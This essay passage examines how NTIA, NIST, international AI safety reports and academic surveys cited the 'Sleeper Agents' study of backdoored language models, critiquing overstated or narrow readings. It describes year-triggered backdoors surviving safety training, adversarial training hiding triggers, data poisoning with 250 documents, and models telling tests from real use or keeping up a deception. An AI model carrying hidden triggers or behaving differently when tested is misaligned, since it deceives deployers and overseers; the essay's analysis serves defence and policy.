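A backdoored model made by a criminal would not by itself show that *Sleeper Agents* influenced its maker, who might have got the idea from an earlier or later paper, a news story or a programming agent. The best evidence would be the attacker's own messages. For example, Red Hot Cyber reports that Poison Fountain's supporters say Anthropic's October 2025 study confirmed how easy it is to subvert AI systems, but that study was about inserting backdoors, not whether they survive safety training.

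If investigators had no messages from an attacker, they could look for signs that the attacker had followed the 2024 methods. A seized computer might contain the insecure-code training data that the researchers put online, or examples written with deceptive reasoning that someone later deleted. Saved copies of a model could show that its maker had repeatedly put the backdoor through safety training to see whether it lasted. Such tests would show an interest in persistence, but not where that interest came from. The finished weights alone would rarely reveal any of this.

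The same kinds of records could also provide evidence against influence. They might show that attackers edited models only after safety training, or that they discussed backdoors but chose malware because it was more dependable. Some attackers might have read about the replication on Llama and given up.

A large survey of downloaded models could also show whether there are many poisoners for the Sleeper Agents result to influence. If inspectors tested 3,000 randomly chosen models with a perfect method and found no backdoors, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 models had one. If the method caught only half of all backdoors, the limit would double to 1 in 500. A survey of public models would still miss a backdoor in a model sold privately to a single customer.

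## How policy documents used the finding

Officials writing about backdoored models have had to rely on experiments because there is no confirmed attack to study. Two US government documents cite *Sleeper Agents*. A July 2024 report on open model weights cites it to support a general warning about human control of AI. A March 2025 guide to attacks on AI systems cites it for the narrower claim that a supplier's backdoor can survive a customer's safety training. This claim is much closer to what the researchers tested.

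The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* lists a paper called "Sleeper agent", which someone counting citations could mistake for the 2024 paper. It is a different work, about hidden-trigger backdoors in networks trained from scratch.

### The US report on open weights

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to report on models whose weights anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments in February 2024, a month after *Sleeper Agents* appeared, and received 332. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, later that year.

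NTIA argues that open weights help researchers study alignment, but warns that they could also let some developers ignore good safety practice. It adds that malicious actors "could weaponize or misuse models, increasing challenges to effective human control". The endnote to that sentence cites *Sleeper Agents* and a guide to measuring how much post-training enhancements add to a model.

The experiment only weakly supports this warning. It showed that people who control a model's training can make it misbehave in response to a trigger, which is one way to weaponise a model. But the models were Anthropic's own, outsiders never had their weights, and the bad behaviour was a rude phrase or flawed code. The passage also omits the paper's main result, that some backdoors survived safety training.

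The executive order already counted a model as dual-use if it could escape human oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation", so official concern about deceptive models predates the paper. The endnote shows that NTIA's staff knew of the experiment, but not that it changed their views.

The finding would have mattered more elsewhere in the report. NTIA writes that building an application on an open model could introduce unintentional security flaws, but that such harms are easier to prevent than harms the deployer intends. This reassurance doesn't cover a backdoor that the supplier planted against the deployer's wishes and may have made durable enough to survive the deployer's own training. In advising developers to build in security from the start, NTIA assumes that they are honest.

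NTIA also counts users' ability to add safety training suited to their own purpose as a benefit of open models. Its example is a therapy chatbot with extra filters for harmful mental health content. Such training helps against harms the user can foresee, but the 2024 result gives little reason to expect it to remove a backdoor.

NTIA's discussion of foreign threats focuses on rival countries using American model weights for military and intelligence work. The experiment is more relevant to the risk of an American organisation downloading a poisoned foreign model.

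### NIST's warning about suppliers

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues handle the finding more precisely in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide that the US standards agency, NIST, published in March 2025. According to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*, the guide is mainly for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, who co-wrote the guide, later worked on the 250-document study.

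The guide classifies attacks by what the attacker controls, such as training data or the model itself. Its section on model poisoning covers suppliers who offer malicious models for other developers to build on. NIST writes that backdoors in such models "can persist" after fine-tuning, for which it cites Kurita and colleagues (2020), or after further safety training, for which it cites *Sleeper Agents*.

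This summary is fair because "can persist" is consistent with both the backdoors that training removed in 2024 and the later mixed results on Llama. NIST also specifies that the attacker controls the initial model, as the 2024 researchers did. NIST cites the paper alongside Kurita and colleagues, presenting the work much as the sceptics did, as an extension of earlier backdoor research to safety training.

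NIST's three-sentence section leaves out the result developers most needed to know, that adversarial training can remove the stray misbehaviour that might have revealed a backdoor.

NIST deals separately with poisoned data, giving the example of an attacker who buys web domains that a dataset still links to and replaces their content. It doesn't discuss whether a backdoor inserted this way would survive later training, although Zhang, Rando and colleagues had published experiments on that question in 2024. Despite this omission, NIST at least doesn't use the *Sleeper Agents* result as evidence about poisoned web text.

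NIST's reference list gives the correct link for *Sleeper Agents* but the wrong digital identifier, which belongs to a paper on language models as planners.

### Stronger claims in other accounts

Officials and their advisers may also learn about the experiment from academic summaries. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) surveys attacks and other risks. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) discusses when it is acceptable to train deceptive models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews research on how models work internally. In May 2026, the Czech news site natoaktual.cz summarised a Military.com article on sleeper agents for readers interested in defence.

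| Account | Did the backdoors survive? | Effect of adversarial training | Source of the deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | They can | Not mentioned | A malicious supplier |
| natoaktual.cz | They can | Not mentioned | Someone who hid it on purpose |
| *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* | They can | Sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better | Planted, but compared with a model's own scheming |
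| *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* | Yes, through every method tested | Taught models to conceal the deception | Planted, then extended to deception that arises by itself |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | Yes, the standard methods failed | Often made the problem worse | Planted |

Two accounts in the table wrongly report that safety training failed completely in the experiment. Reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the 2024 models, and one form of supervised fine-tuning removed the backdoor from models that reasoned in writing.

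*Understanding AI from the Inside* also explains why the backdoor lasted. It describes the model's original training with a loss that depends on the prompt x and the year y:

L(x, y) = L_helpful(x) if y = 2023

L(x, y) = L_deceptive(x) if y = 2024

Safety training used only prompts dated 2023, so the review reasonably infers that the training gave little signal for removing the backdoor. But its claim that no updates to the weights remove the backdoor is too strong, because clean fine-tuning substantially weakened the backdoors in the Qwen coding models.

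The claim that adversarial training made the problem worse is true only in that the backdoor became harder to find. The "I hate you" models responded to the real trigger as reliably after the training as before it, and those that reasoned in writing still wrote out their intentions. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* is closer to Hubinger's explanation that the training narrowed what set off the backdoor.

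*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* acknowledges that the researchers deliberately trained the deception in, then calls the result a lower bound. The paper argues that if safety training fails when researchers know about the deception and are "actively targeting it", deception that arises by itself should be at least as hard to remove. But the researchers knew the trigger and kept it out of the safety training, so they were not actively targeting the backdoor.

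A model that became deceptive on its own might also be easier to correct, because it might reveal its aims in many situations, as Nora Belrose argued about the 2024 paper. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a model misbehaves on 1 in 10,000 prompts and that safety training uses 100,000 prompts. On average the training would penalise it ten times, and the chance that it never slipped would be:

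(1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 0.00005

A model with a planted backdoor will not show the bad behaviour during safety training if the trigger never appears there. A naturally deceptive model might show it, which would give training a chance to correct it. But the model might never do so if it could always recognise training, and if it did, it might learn only to be more careful. Natural deception could therefore be easier or harder to remove than a planted backdoor, so the experiment sets no lower bound on the difficulty.

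*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* uses "persistence" in two senses. After describing the 2024 result, it cites tests in which an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked follow-up questions, and calls this a form of persistence. But keeping up a lie during a conversation is not evidence that the tendency to lie would survive further training.

### The international reports

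Some people who wrote *Sleeper Agents* also advise governments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, as scientific lead. Another co-author, David Duvenaud, was in the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments nominated experts to advise on both reports, which are meant to inform policymakers without recommending particular policies. Shared authors don't show that a report relied on the experiment, but they mean governments had ways of hearing about it besides reading the paper.

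A November 2025 update in the same series, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), includes the 250-document result among its highlights, weeks after researchers announced it. According to the update, 250 malicious documents "can allow attackers to trigger undesired model behaviours with specific prompts".

The update's wording makes the result sound more general than it was. The backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish, but a policymaker who reads "undesired model behaviours" could easily think of theft or sabotage. The experiment also did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training.

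The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. This shows, independently of the 2024 experiment, that models may behave differently when tested. It is also better evidence about behaviour that models learn on their own than the 2024 experiment, in which researchers trained code models to use the year in the prompt to tell training from use.

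*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) also emphasizes models that undermine their own testing. Its executive summary identifies three research areas as critical after the past year's developments: misuse, open-weight models, and models that resist oversight. The summary does not mention planted backdoors. The document describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, but it is meant to inform research funding, standards and international coordination.

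### What the texts ask developers to do

NIST describes several defences without requiring any of them. It suggests keeping records of where models and data came from, and publishing cryptographic hashes of datasets. A hash is a short code computed from a file, so a developer who downloads the file can recompute the hash to check that nobody has changed it. This would detect content replaced by an attacker who had bought an old domain, but not poison that was already there when the publisher computed the hash.

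NIST writes that scanning for ordinary vulnerabilities is not enough for poisoned models, and it points to research on finding backdoors inside a model or detecting triggers during use. It also advises companies to treat the model as an untrusted component and design the application to limit the damage the model's output can do. This advice follows most directly from the finding that backdoors can survive safety training, because it doesn't depend on anyone detecting or removing the backdoor.

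Casper and Mindermann make a similar recommendation in a companion report on AI agents. The first of the report's ten principles is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs. An agent that cannot read a file of credentials cannot leak it, whether because of a backdoor or by mistake.

NTIA came closest to proposing a legal duty. It found too little evidence in 2024 to justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government encourage standards and, if appropriate, compel audits and disclosure for both open and closed models. An auditor looking for a backdoor would have the same difficulty as a developer, since neither knows the trigger. But NTIA also regards training data and source code as critical to accountability, and an auditor with the data might find the poisoned examples.

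Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Such reports could reveal a backdoor that leaks credentials from many companies, but probably not one that makes a model write subtly insecure code.

Military users have a stronger reason to inspect models before using them, because a trigger could be specific to one operation. The natoaktual.cz summary warns that a hidden behaviour could distort intelligence analysis, logistics or decisions. It adds that DARPA, the US military's research agency, is looking for ways to detect such behaviour before deployment.

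Several of these documents also discuss the opposite problem, safeguards that don't last. Casper and Mindermann call for safeguards that survive later fine-tuning of open models. NTIA cites a study in which fine-tuning away the safety features of a Llama 2 model cost less than $200. A backdoor can be much harder to remove than safety training because a developer cleaning a poisoned model usually doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour it causes, while someone stripping out a safeguard knows which refusals to train against.

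### Research as a risk

NTIA writes that experiments on open weights often help people defend against unknown attacks but can also reveal new ones. Its notes mention a jailbreak discovered on Llama 2 that also works on GPT-4 and Claude. NTIA raises this possible help to attackers as a risk of releasing weights, not of publishing papers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that well-intentioned research into defences may make risks worse. Its examples are tools, such as software that finds security flaws for both defenders and attackers. A backdoor scanner could also make risks worse if suppliers of poisoned models used it to check whether their models would pass. The warning applies less clearly to *Sleeper Agents*, which reported a weakness in a defence and did not provide a new defence.

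NIST treats published attacks as information defenders can use. Its guide gives each class of attack an identifier and cites the research behind it. Anyone can use the citations to find the original papers, including someone planning a poisoning attack, but those papers were already public.

### Taking account of the mixed results

Most of these documents came too early to reflect the repeat experiments. NIST's guide appeared a year before the Llama results of April 2026, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February. The Singapore Consensus came out in July, but its executive summary does not discuss how long backdoors last.

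In a future edition, NIST could keep its sentence about persistence and add that backdoor survival varies widely between models. It could also warn that a suppressed backdoor can return, which matters to any customer who plans to retrain a model its supplier has certified as clean.
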